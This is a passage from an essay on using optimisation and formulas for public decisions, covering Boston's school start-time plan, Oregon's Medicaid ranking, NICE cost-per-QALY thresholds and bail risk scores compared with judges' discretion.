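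The Mendell, a primary school, would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, a lawyer who worked long days and had a five-year-old there, would have to leave his child in school and after-school care for up to eleven hours. Other parents couldn't afford care at all. The Boston.com explainer *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) cites a parent's estimate of more than $700 a month for two children at one YMCA, a third of the monthly income of a family of four at the poverty line. At the committee's next meeting, Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, asked who was going to pay for it.

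At the Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other children, the first bell would move from 8:30 to 7:15. Lucy Karp, a three-year-old pupil there, used a walker, attended with a nurse and was given her breakfast overnight through a feeding tube. Her family needed almost two hours to leave the house. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools like hers.

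Many high-school pupils and their parents welcomed the plan, and so did some parents of younger children. But a petition against it gathered more than 8,000 signatures. The Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, called the plan "shameful". Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, said that no school's time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, and she threatened to vote against the schools' budget.

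The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule on 22 December. In a letter, he maintained that it would achieve the district's academic goals but admitted that it had disrupted families more than officials intended. *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* (Dorchester Reporter) prints the letter in full. Chang left the job about six months later (West, 2022).

Officials had solved the problem they set, and nobody showed that their schedule failed to meet the objective, which the committee had agreed on beforehand. Bertsimas and colleagues write that their method lets leaders base decisions on "an objective standard agreed upon by the community", but the city had agreed only on a list of aims. Thousands of schedules fit that list, and people could support every item on it without accepting a 7:15 start for their own children. Boston rejected the schedule but kept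 the policy, and with it the objective.

### Why families refused

The MIT team suspected that better-off parents were defending an advantage. They made this case to Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who had put his name to a newspaper article criticising the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito says that the team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where only about 15% of pupils are white. He came to think that the plan was better for most people, and that families would have agreed if they had understood its purpose.

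This is partly right, since the best times had gone to richer areas and should have rotated decades earlier. But a photograph of a weekday meeting shows only the people who could attend. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, arguing that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with hours they couldn't change. The primary-school figures support their objection, since a black family whose only child was six had a higher chance of an early start under the fairer schedule than under the old one.

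Poor consultation explains more. The district held 17 community meetings and surveyed thousands of parents and staff, but it asked which start times they liked, not what they would do if school started two hours earlier or later. Poorer families also answered the survey less often. The parents who stood to lose most found out after the vote, and their losses were specific, while the gains in sleep and savings seemed vague.

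Better consultation would probably have shown that the objective gave too little weight to the size of the change. A parent may organise her job, her childcare and an older child's journey around a 9:30 start that she never much liked. The satisfaction score includes her dislike of 9:30 but not the arrangements she has made around it. A penalty for large changes, or a constraint like Wu's one-hour limit, would be easy to add. Ito mentions that the team could also have ruled out the earliest finishing times. But the old times were unfair and, as Goodman observes, more stability would have meant less equity.

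The remaining issue is the particulars of each family, on which Samuel's case depends. The model has one number for how bad a 7:15 start is for the Henderson School, so no choice of weights can distinguish between Lucy Karp's father and the mother there who was delighted that her three children would be home earlier. Routing also involves many particulars, but the district could handle those because its staff already knew most of them, could write them down as constraints, and could correct individual routes afterwards. WBUR points out that the district offered parents letters to their employers and transfers to other schools, but no way to have the computer recalculate the start time for a single school.

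The two projects also differed in how much they disrupted families. The new routes did not lengthen the average ride or walk, so few families had reason to complain, while the new schedule required thousands of them to reorganise their days. This difference, rather than any contrast between physical and moral questions, may have decided the outcome. If so, a routing plan that imposes heavy losses should also fail, and people should be able to accept new start times if the disruption is small enough.

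### Louisville and San Francisco

Louisville, Kentucky, offers some evidence for the first half of that prediction. *Don't throw technology at it* (Hurst, 2023) describes how the city's school district, which was short of drivers in 2023, paid a company called AlphaRoute $265,000 to redesign its bus routes. The number of routes fell from 730 to 600, and the first day of school was chaotic. The cut was about 18%, the same proportion that the MIT program had found possible in Boston, where officials chose to remove only 50 buses at first. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, doubts that the algorithm was to blame and argues that what people decide to optimise usually matters more than how they do it. But the district had too few drivers to keep the old routes, so it may not have been able to start with a smaller cut.

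In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its start times, because California had passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30. With Martin and Zhen Lian of Yale, he looked for schedules that were good enough without badly overrunning the bus budget, instead of a single best one. This resembles satisficing, though the program still optimised within the limits officials set. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, a simpler estimate of bus costs let the program produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials added constraints by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet, looked at the resulting schedule and tried again.

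All 133 schools changed their times in 2021, and the district saved more than $5 million a year. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' paper on the project, calls this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States. In a survey the next year, most of the primary-school families and staff who responded approved of the change. *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster from Georgia Tech, gives families' average satisfaction as only 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral, and 2.98 for African American families.

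San Francisco shows that people can accept optimised start times, but it is weak evidence for deciding them by calculation. The law already required high schools to change their times, and lessons were online because of the pandemic, so many families had no school run to disrupt. Boston's officials had neither advantage. Still, the team's change of method is informative. In Boston, the team tried to collect the city's values and put them in the objective. In San Francisco, it left much of that to officials, who could recognise a bad schedule without having to list in advance everything that would make it bad.

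### Delayed flights

Air-traffic scheduling, another of Samuel's examples of tasks fit for optimisation, also involves deciding who loses. Suppose a storm limits an airport to one landing every ten minutes, and four planes are due at noon. One airline has two jets with 200 passengers each, and another has two smaller planes with 50 each. To minimise the passengers' total waiting time, the controller should land both big jets first, at 12:00 and 12:10.

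| Landing order | Passenger-minutes of delay | Average wait on the big jets | Average wait on the small planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big, big, small, small | 4,500 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Big, small, big, small | 6,000 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

The first order saves 1,500 passenger-minutes, but if the controller uses it in every storm, the smaller airline always waits longest. If she counts planes instead of passengers, every order totals 60 minutes, so she can't use the total to choose a fair order over an unfair one.

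When a storm or congestion cuts an airport's capacity, American controllers generally hand out landing slots in the order of the original timetable. Each airline can then swap slots among its own flights, for instance to avoid delaying a plane full of people with tight connections. The controllers don't need to know about those connections, just as a government with a carbon price doesn't need to know each factory's costs. The airlines helped to design the system in the 1990s, before any of them knew whose flights the next storm would delay. Boston's parents had no comparable chance, because each already had a start time that a new schedule could take away.

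## Ranking medical treatments by cost and benefit

When a health service buys an expensive drug, other patients go without whatever the money would have bought. Most of them never find out, so they cannot object as the families who stood to lose could when Boston published its new school timetable. Health economists try to account for those patients by measuring every treatment's benefit on one scale and funding the treatments that do the most good for the money.

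### Quality-adjusted life years

The usual scale is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as one QALY, a year in poorer health as a fraction of one, and being dead as zero. Researchers get the fractions by asking people to compare states of health. They might ask a woman how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with severe arthritis. If she answers seven, she values each year with arthritis at 0.7. An operation that frees her from arthritis for ten years gains 10 × 0.3 = 3 QALYs, the same as a drug that gives somebody else three extra years in full health.

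Suppose a health service has £1 million to spend on three treatments.

| Treatment | Patients | Cost per patient | QALYs gained per patient | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | £2,000 | 1 | £2,000 |
| B | 50 | £10,000 | 2 | £5,000 |
| C | 10 | £50,000 | 2.5 | £20,000 |

If it starts with the treatments that cost the least per QALY, it can treat everyone who needs A or B for £700,000, and six of the ten people who need C with the money left over. This gains a total of 215 QALYs. If it treats the C patients first, because each of them gains the most, and then everyone who needs A, it can afford B for only 30 people and the total falls to 185.

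The service can also use the ranking to decide whether to fund a new drug. The last £100,000 in the first plan pays for two people to have C, which gains 5 QALYs. A new drug that costs £25,000 per QALY would gain only 4 QALYs for the same money, so the service should turn it down.

Working down the list is certain to give the largest total only if the service can fund part of a programme. With £100,000, it would first fund a £60,000 programme worth 12 QALYs and could not then afford either of two £50,000 programmes worth 9 each, which together would have gained 18. The loss is small when each programme costs little compared with the budget. A more serious problem is that ranking this way assumes only the total counts, so a tiny gain for each of a hundred people can count as much as saving one person's life.

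### Oregon's list

In 1989 Oregon set out to ration Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which states run with some federal funding. The state covered only some of its poor residents. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, wanted to cover everyone below the poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list the state could afford to go.

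The commission's first draft, in May 1990, ranked about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment by

cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

with the lowest figure at the top. The commissioners took the quality weights from a telephone survey of about a thousand Oregonians. In a 1991 article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, the doctor David Hadorn printed the figures for two pairs of near neighbours on the list.

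| Treatment | Improvement (0 to 1) | Years | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth with exposed pulp | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $117.60 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $117.80 | 372 |
| Splints for a jaw-joint disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | $122.20 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $122.50 | 377 |

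In an ectopic pregnancy the embryo grows outside the womb, and the mother can bleed to death. Surgery costs $4,015 and gives her 0.71 × 48 = 34.08 units of benefit, or $117.80 a unit. Capping a tooth gives only 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 units, but it is so cheap that a unit costs about $119. That figure uses inputs Hadorn had rounded. His own figure was below $117.80, so tooth capping ranked one place above the surgery.

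The commissioners thought this absurd and started again. They sorted the treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by how important they thought each was. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life came last. The commissioners then ranked the treatments within each category and moved any that still looked out of place. According to the federal Office of Technology Assessment, they moved more than half of the treatments by at least 25 places. Surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy rose into the top ten. Dixon and Welch (1991), in *Priority setting*, describe the result, a ranking of 714 pairs, as a cost-utility formula that also took in public attitudes and values, which seems to overstate the formula's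 role.

Oregon needed federal permission to drop treatments from Medicaid, and in August 1992 the federal health department refused. Officials found considerable evidence that the ranking was based on the premise that life with a disability is worth less than life without one, which conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The survey had asked members of the public, most of whom were not disabled, how bad it would be to live with various limitations.

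Some commentators thought the refusal legally doubtful, but it pointed to a real difficulty with QALYs. If a year with paralysis counts as 0.6 of a healthy year, curing the paralysis gains 0.4 a year. Saving the life of someone who will remain paralysed then gains only 0.6 a year, compared with 1 for someone in full health. Officials could remove that disadvantage by counting a year with paralysis as 1, but then curing paralysis would gain nothing. QALYs use the same weight to measure both the benefit of a cure and the value of saving a paralysed person's life, and no single number is right for both.

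Oregon dropped the survey. The commission now ranked treatments mainly by how well they prevented death, used cost only to break ties, and again adjusted the ranking by hand. The Clinton administration approved this version in March 1993. It took effect in February 1994 and covered the first 565 of 696 treatments. More than 100,000 people gained insurance. The health-policy researcher Tammy Tengs and her colleagues later compared Oregon's ranking with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found no significant relationship.

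### Why the first list failed

Hadorn thought better data would not have fixed the first list. People feel a duty to rescue an identifiable person whose life is in danger, regardless of what the same money could do elsewhere. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen named this the rule of rescue in 1986. Adding up benefits leaves this duty out, because it treats saving a woman who is bleeding in the emergency room as 34 units of benefit that the state could equally well get from dental care.

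But the members of the commission were reading a list on which every patient was a statistic, not looking at a woman in an emergency room. They seem to have objected to the idea that many small benefits can add up to one very large one. That objection doesn't depend on knowing who the patient is. There is some experimental support for it. In 1996 the doctor Peter Ubel and his colleagues found that people's ratings of how bad various conditions were did not predict how they would ration care between them. When asked to choose, people gave far more priority to saving lives than their ratings implied.

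David Eddy, a doctor and expert on medical decision-making, replied to the critics of cost-effectiveness later in 1991. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to the editor about his review, lists the errors he found: the cost data were wrong, the survey described states of health too vaguely, and the commission left out values that matter to people and misapplied the method.

Hadorn's own figures show how much imprecision could matter. The benefit of capping a tooth is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the survey was out by up to 0.04 either way, a unit of benefit could cost anywhere from $79 to $238, enough to move the treatment far up or down the list. An error of 0.04 in the benefit of removing an appendix changes the cost per unit by only about $5. The minor treatments near the top of such a list are therefore likely to include many whose benefit was overestimated, the same problem that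 spoiled Markowitz's portfolios.

Eddy also thought that people were wrong to compare one tooth cap with one operation for ectopic pregnancy. The state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation, so the list implied that 105 caps do as much good as the operation, which is easier to believe than that one cap does. The list also didn't require anyone to choose between the two treatments. They ranked 371 and 372 out of some 1,600, so any budget the legislature was likely to pass would probably have covered both.

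It's still not obvious that 105 sound teeth are worth a woman's life. The letter lists the rule of rescue among the values Eddy thought the commission had left out, so he and Hadorn disagreed less about whether it matters than about whether a formula can include it. A formula can include it as a weight. If the commission multiplied the benefit of saving a life by ten, the operation would equal about 1,050 caps instead of 105. Someone who thinks no number of teeth could equal a life will reject any such weight and always put lifesaving first. But a state with a limited budget would then have to fund every treatment with the slightest chance of preventing a death before it treated any toothache, which hardly anyone wants. A large but finite weight seems closer to what people believe, which favours Eddy, though he would still have to determine its size.

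### The threshold in England

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses new medicines one at a time, rather than ranking every treatment, and compares each with the care that patients already get. Suppose a new drug costs £24,000 more than current treatment and provides 0.8 more quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). It costs £24,000 ÷ 0.8 = £30,000 per extra QALY, and NICE compares that figure with a threshold.

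For most of its history, NICE used a cost-effectiveness range of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a drug below the range could expect approval and a drug above it was considered not cost-effective. For a drug within the range, a committee also considered factors such as how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000. NICE applies the new range to new appraisals and those under way, but doesn't routinely reopen old refusals.

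Since 2022 NICE has also given extra weight to treatments for severe illness. Its analysts estimate how many QALYs patients on current treatment will lose compared with healthy people of the same age and sex. If patients lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85% of the QALYs a healthy person would expect, each QALY from the new drug counts as 1.2. If they lose at least 18 QALYs, or 95%, each counts as 1.7. The drug in the example would then cost £25,000 or about £17,600 per weighted QALY, instead of £30,000. This is roughly the change that Eddy's analysis suggests, although the weight depends on how much health patients lose rather than on whether anyone can identify them.

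For some drugs for very rare diseases, the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. NICE says this is because such drugs are hard to develop and to test on so few patients. The higher threshold isn't based on the patients' need, so someone with a rare disease can get a drug that the health service would refuse to someone equally ill with a common disease.

The committees can consider things that the formula misses, such as the views of patients, carers and clinicians and how a treatment has performed outside trials (NICE, 2025). NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, but each decision is for a whole group of patients. A patient and her doctor should decide whether she takes the drug, because they know more about her than any committee could.

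### Who chose the new threshold

The British government announced the higher range on 1 December 2025 as part of a deal with the United States. EU Reporter's *NGOs challenge UK-US medicines pricing deal* describes the deal as a way to avoid American tariffs and reports that two campaign groups were preparing a possible legal challenge. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that parts of the deal, including the higher threshold, closely matched long-standing demands from PhRMA, the American drug companies' lobby group.

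Ministers had no legal power to set the threshold, according to an answer to Parliament printed in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), so they changed the regulations to give themselves that power. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises the 203 responses to its consultation. Three-quarters opposed a plan to let NICE skip consultation when it changes its methods on a minister's orders, and many feared political interference. The government went ahead anyway, arguing that elected politicians should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that NICE keeps control of the rest of its methods.

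That is reasonable if the threshold represents how much the country wants to spend on new drugs. But in the example with three treatments, the threshold came from what the service would have to give up, and ministers cannot change that by decree while the budget is fixed. The health economist Karl Claxton and his colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If that is still roughly right, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one provided by a drug bought at £35,000 per QALY. The government has promised to spend more on medicines, and if the money comes from outside the health budget, taxpayers or other public services will bear the loss instead.

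The patients who gain from the higher threshold are much easier to count than those who lose. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. In November 2026, the British drug industry's trade body put the number of patients who could benefit at 15,000 a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). A matching figure for those who miss out on other care would have to come from a statistical model, and none of them could say publicly that they had missed a hip operation because of spending on somebody else's drug. In this respect the rule of rescue helps the companies that sell new drugs.

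A less public change in 2026 may matter as much for some patients. In August, NICE adopted new quality-of-life weights based on a survey of the public. NICE reports that university researchers analysed past appraisals and found that the new weights raised the cost per QALY by an average of 59% for treatments that don't affect how long people live. Suppose a painkiller costs £10,000 a year and under the old weights raised a patient's quality of life by 0.4, so that a QALY cost £25,000. If the new survey puts the improvement at 0.25, a QALY costs £40,000, and the drug goes from the bottom of the new range to well above the top, although neither the drug nor the patient's pain has changed. Writing for the industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warns in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that patients could lose access to such medicines. The trade body has an interest in saying so,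 but the arithmetic supports the warning.

### Trade-offs that nobody calculates

Defenders of calculation have an answer to people who find it distasteful. A government that refuses to put a monetary value on life still funds some ways of saving lives and not others, and those choices imply values whether or not anyone works them out. If it pays $1 million to save a year of life in one programme and refuses to pay $100,000 in another, it treats a year in the first as worth at least ten times a year in the second.

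These estimates vary widely. Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical treatment, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. In a summary for the NCPA, an American think tank, Tengs cites heart transplants, at $158,000 per year of life, and controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million.

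Tengs and John Graham of Harvard then estimated how many early deaths resulted from this inconsistency. The 185 measures for which they had national figures cost about $21 billion a year and prevented about 57,000 early deaths. If the country had spent the same money on the most cost-effective of these measures, it could have prevented about 60,000 more, a difference Graham called "statistical murder".

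The law professor Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, attacks that phrase and Graham's use of the figure. Many of the most expensive environmental rules in the data never took effect, so nobody was spending money on them that the government could have redirected, and the 60,000 deaths are not a count of people whom regulation kills each year. She also argues that the research rests on disputed moral judgements about whose lives are worth saving. For example, Tengs and her colleagues discounted future years of life at 5%, so a year saved three decades from now counted for less than a quarter of a year saved today. Discounting makes controls on a substance that causes cancer decades later look expensive, even if they save as many people as a measure that prevents immediate deaths.

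Their measure also counted only deaths. For a rule that keeps lead out of drinking water, it would count the lives saved but not the children who learn to read more easily. Making spending consistent with such a measure could make things worse. A health service that consistently counted only years of life would almost never pay for a hip replacement. An inconsistent committee would do better if it paid for some hip replacements because the patients were in pain.

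This weakens the case for following the ranking more than the case for calculating it. Separate agencies often make these decisions under separate laws, so the implied numbers may not reflect anyone's considered judgement, but people still die for lack of the cheaper programme. When two programmes differ by a factor of thirty, somebody should have to explain what the expensive one achieves that the measure leaves out. Sometimes there will be a good explanation, and the measure will need changing. Oregon's commissioners discovered the faults in their measure by calculating a ranked list and reading it.

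## Bail decisions: a formula against a judge's reading of the case

Oregon's commissioners overruled their formula when they disliked its results, and nobody could measure whether the ranking they made by hand was better. Bail decisions are easier to check. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, must first put up money, or has to stay in jail. In many courts she sees a formula's risk score, which she can ignore. If the defendant goes home, the court later finds out whether he came back for his hearings and whether the police arrested him again. Researchers can therefore study whether judges do better or worse when they depart from the formula.

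### Why a rule might fail

Samuel's premise that the right answer depends on context is much older than computers. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that an educated person looks for only as much precision as a subject allows, and that demanding proofs from an orator is as foolish as accepting plausibility from a mathematician. He thought ethics allows only conclusions that hold for the most part. Later in the book, he argues that because laws have to use general terms, even a carefully written law will eventually give the wrong result in some case. The judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone.

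A defender of rules can reply that the lawmaker should add another clause. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that good moral judgement does not depend on having the right principles, however many clauses they contain. In *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he bases this view, called particularism, on what he calls the holism of reasons: a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. For example, if something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The drug changes which conclusion the red look supports, rather than outweighing it. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but a protester may have reason to do it because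 it is illegal.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross had already doubted that any exceptionless rule could tell a person what she ought to do overall. But he thought some features always count the same way, so that having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, even if something more urgent outweighs it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, some particularists, including Dancy, doubt even that. A formula such as 3x + 2y relies on an assumption at least as strong as Ross's, since each hour at the food bank adds three points whatever else is going on. If Dancy is right, an hour might add three points in one situation and subtract three in another.

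Formulas can handle some of this. Suppose a risk score adds two points for a missed court date. One defendant missed his because he was in hospital, and he went to the courthouse the next morning to explain. His missed date is, if anything, a sign that he will come back. The score can allow for this by taking off three points if a defendant who missed a date was in hospital. Statisticians call this an interaction, and software can find interactions in past cases without anyone listing them. Dancy's argument therefore requires both that a feature can count against release in one case and for it in another, and that the exceptions are too varied for any list to cover. Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and", which usually joins things but also begins "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker can handle new uses without looking for a core meaning that they all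 share.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons, and that some features, such as causing an animal to suffer, always seem to count against an act. In the bail example, a missed court date matters only as evidence of whether the defendant will miss another. It can suggest that another absence is more likely or less likely, depending on the case, but the judge is always trying to predict the same thing. This makes bail a limited test of particularism. The law specifies what the judge must predict, so a formula could predict it better than the judge and still leave open how much the prediction should matter.

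### Clinicians and formulas

In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to statistical prediction much as Dancy objects to principles in ethics. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so, because something else about him may make it certain that he will or won't. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also practised as a therapist, thought the practical question was who makes fewer mistakes. In a 1954 book, he reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on matters such as who would do well in training or return to crime. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

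Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he broke his leg this morning, you should ignore the equation. A broken leg is easy to verify, makes the trip very unlikely, and is too rare for the equation to include. Few of the facts that make experts want to overrule a formula meet all three conditions.

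Suppose a formula is right in 70 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses its prediction in 20 of the 100. If she picks those 20 no better than at random, the formula was right in about 14 of them. She therefore spoils about 14 correct predictions and fixes about six wrong ones, and the total right falls from 70 to about 62. She improves on the formula only if it was wrong in more than half of the cases she reverses.

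*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experts were often about as accurate as the formulas, but they did relatively worse when they had interview material. This casts some doubt on the idea that a judge learns a lot from talking to the defendant.

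### New York's bail decisions

Between 2008 and 2013, judges in New York City made about 758,000 decisions about pre-trial release. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on the records of some of these cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, and tested it on others. New York law required judges to consider only that risk, not whether the defendant was dangerous. The program used the defendant's charges, prior record and age, but not race or anything that happened at the hearing. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

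This result may make the judges look worse than they are, because nobody knows what the defendants they jailed would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, gives the example of a gang tattoo, which a judge may see but which may be missing from a program's data. Suppose a judge jails a man because of his tattoo. The program might recommend releasing him because most released defendants with his record came back to court, but those defendants may not have had gang tattoos.

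Kleinberg and his colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, since cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The program then jails the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If eight of those ten failed to appear, only ten failures remain among the other 80 people, compared with the strict judge's 14. This comparison doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90.

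The program did better than the stricter judges on this test. For the city as a whole, the team estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved from what released defendants with similar records did. In that simulation, the program could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. It could do so while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. Even if the true gains were half as large, thousands of people would have stayed out of jail with no increase in missed court dates.

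A judge might reply that minimising failures to appear was never her only aim. The economist Ashesh Rambachan therefore looked for errors that a judge's priorities could not explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants pose.

### When judges overrule the score

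Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges already saw a risk score and often overruled it. The law there lets bail judges consider only facts that bear on the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A judge who releases more people than the score recommends will usually see more missed court dates and new crimes, but that may only mean that she is more lenient. Angelova and her colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those that following the score would have produced at the same release rate.

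On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the score on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and worse judges overruled the score about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the score left out. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when deciding whether to set cash bail. The worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also put too much weight on details such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent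 crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

This partly supports Aristotle, since a few judges saw things that a general rule missed. But a clerk could record a defendant's mental health and income, and the score could then use them. It is unclear whether the better judges would still outperform the score after that, as the particularist's argument requires. Courts would also find it hard to reserve discretion for the judges who use it well. These judges had about the same experience and politics as the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, so a court would have to identify them from their past results.

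Reading the case, as judges call it, may also be simpler than it sounds. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a study of bail decisions in the United Kingdom, which found that judges relied on a few cues and checked them in a consistent order. This procedure is also a formula, though nobody had written it down or tested it.

### Scores in use

Giving judges a score has not yet helped much, even if most of them do worse than the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often overrule them.

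The scores are also weaker than the program in the New York study may suggest. Most are simple formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Given one defendant who will get into trouble and one who won't, a typical pre-trial score rates the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

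Some of the best recent evidence comes from a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which judges saw a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, for some defendants and not for others. The score uses age and eight facts about a defendant's criminal history. At this stage the judges decided without meeting the defendants, from a file with the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record they chose to look up.

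Judges who didn't see the score released about 18% of defendants without cash bail. Those who saw it released about 24%, although it recommended release for nearly two-thirds. So the score had some effect, but judges who disagreed with a recommendation to release usually kept to their own view.

When the score recommended release but the judge hadn't seen it, 9.8% of the defendants she released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those from whom she demanded cash. She may have noticed a warning sign in the officer's account. But demanding cash may also have made new arrests more likely, for instance by keeping people in jail long enough to lose their jobs. Imai and colleagues caution that these raw figures can't show which decisions were correct.

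Attention to context is meant to help the defendant, but judges also respond to things that have nothing to do with the defendant, including their own careers. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied Kentucky, where judges began to receive explicit recommendations in some cases while the predictions stayed the same. It found that recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, it could help her justify the decision if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

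### From a forecast to a decision

Even a perfect estimate of risk doesn't tell a judge whom to jail. Suppose that wrongly releasing someone is k times as bad as wrongly jailing someone, and that jail prevents the misconduct. If a defendant has a probability p of getting into trouble, jailing him does less expected harm than releasing him when k × p is greater than 1 − p, which works out as

p > 1/(1 + k)

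Data about defendants cannot show which value of k is right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6 the judge should jail anyone whose risk is above 28%, and at 15 anyone whose risk is above about 6%. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. He was writing about verdicts, but a judge who applied his ratio to bail would set k at 1/10 and jail only people whose risk was above 91%.

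The calculation also assumes that jail or bail works equally well on everyone. Suppose Adam and Ben each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut Adam's chance to 10% but leave Ben's at 40%. A risk score rates them the same because it predicts only what happens without bail, but demanding cash from Ben would cost him money without reducing his chance of arrest. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those whom bail would keep out of trouble, those whom it would push into crime, and those who would offend regardless. They propose scores that depend on which kind a defendant is likely to be and on how bad each mistake would be. This improves the formula, but a person still has to decide how bad each mistake is.

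### Two standards of fairness

In 2016, journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica argued that a risk score called COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the score, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova showed that they are connected.

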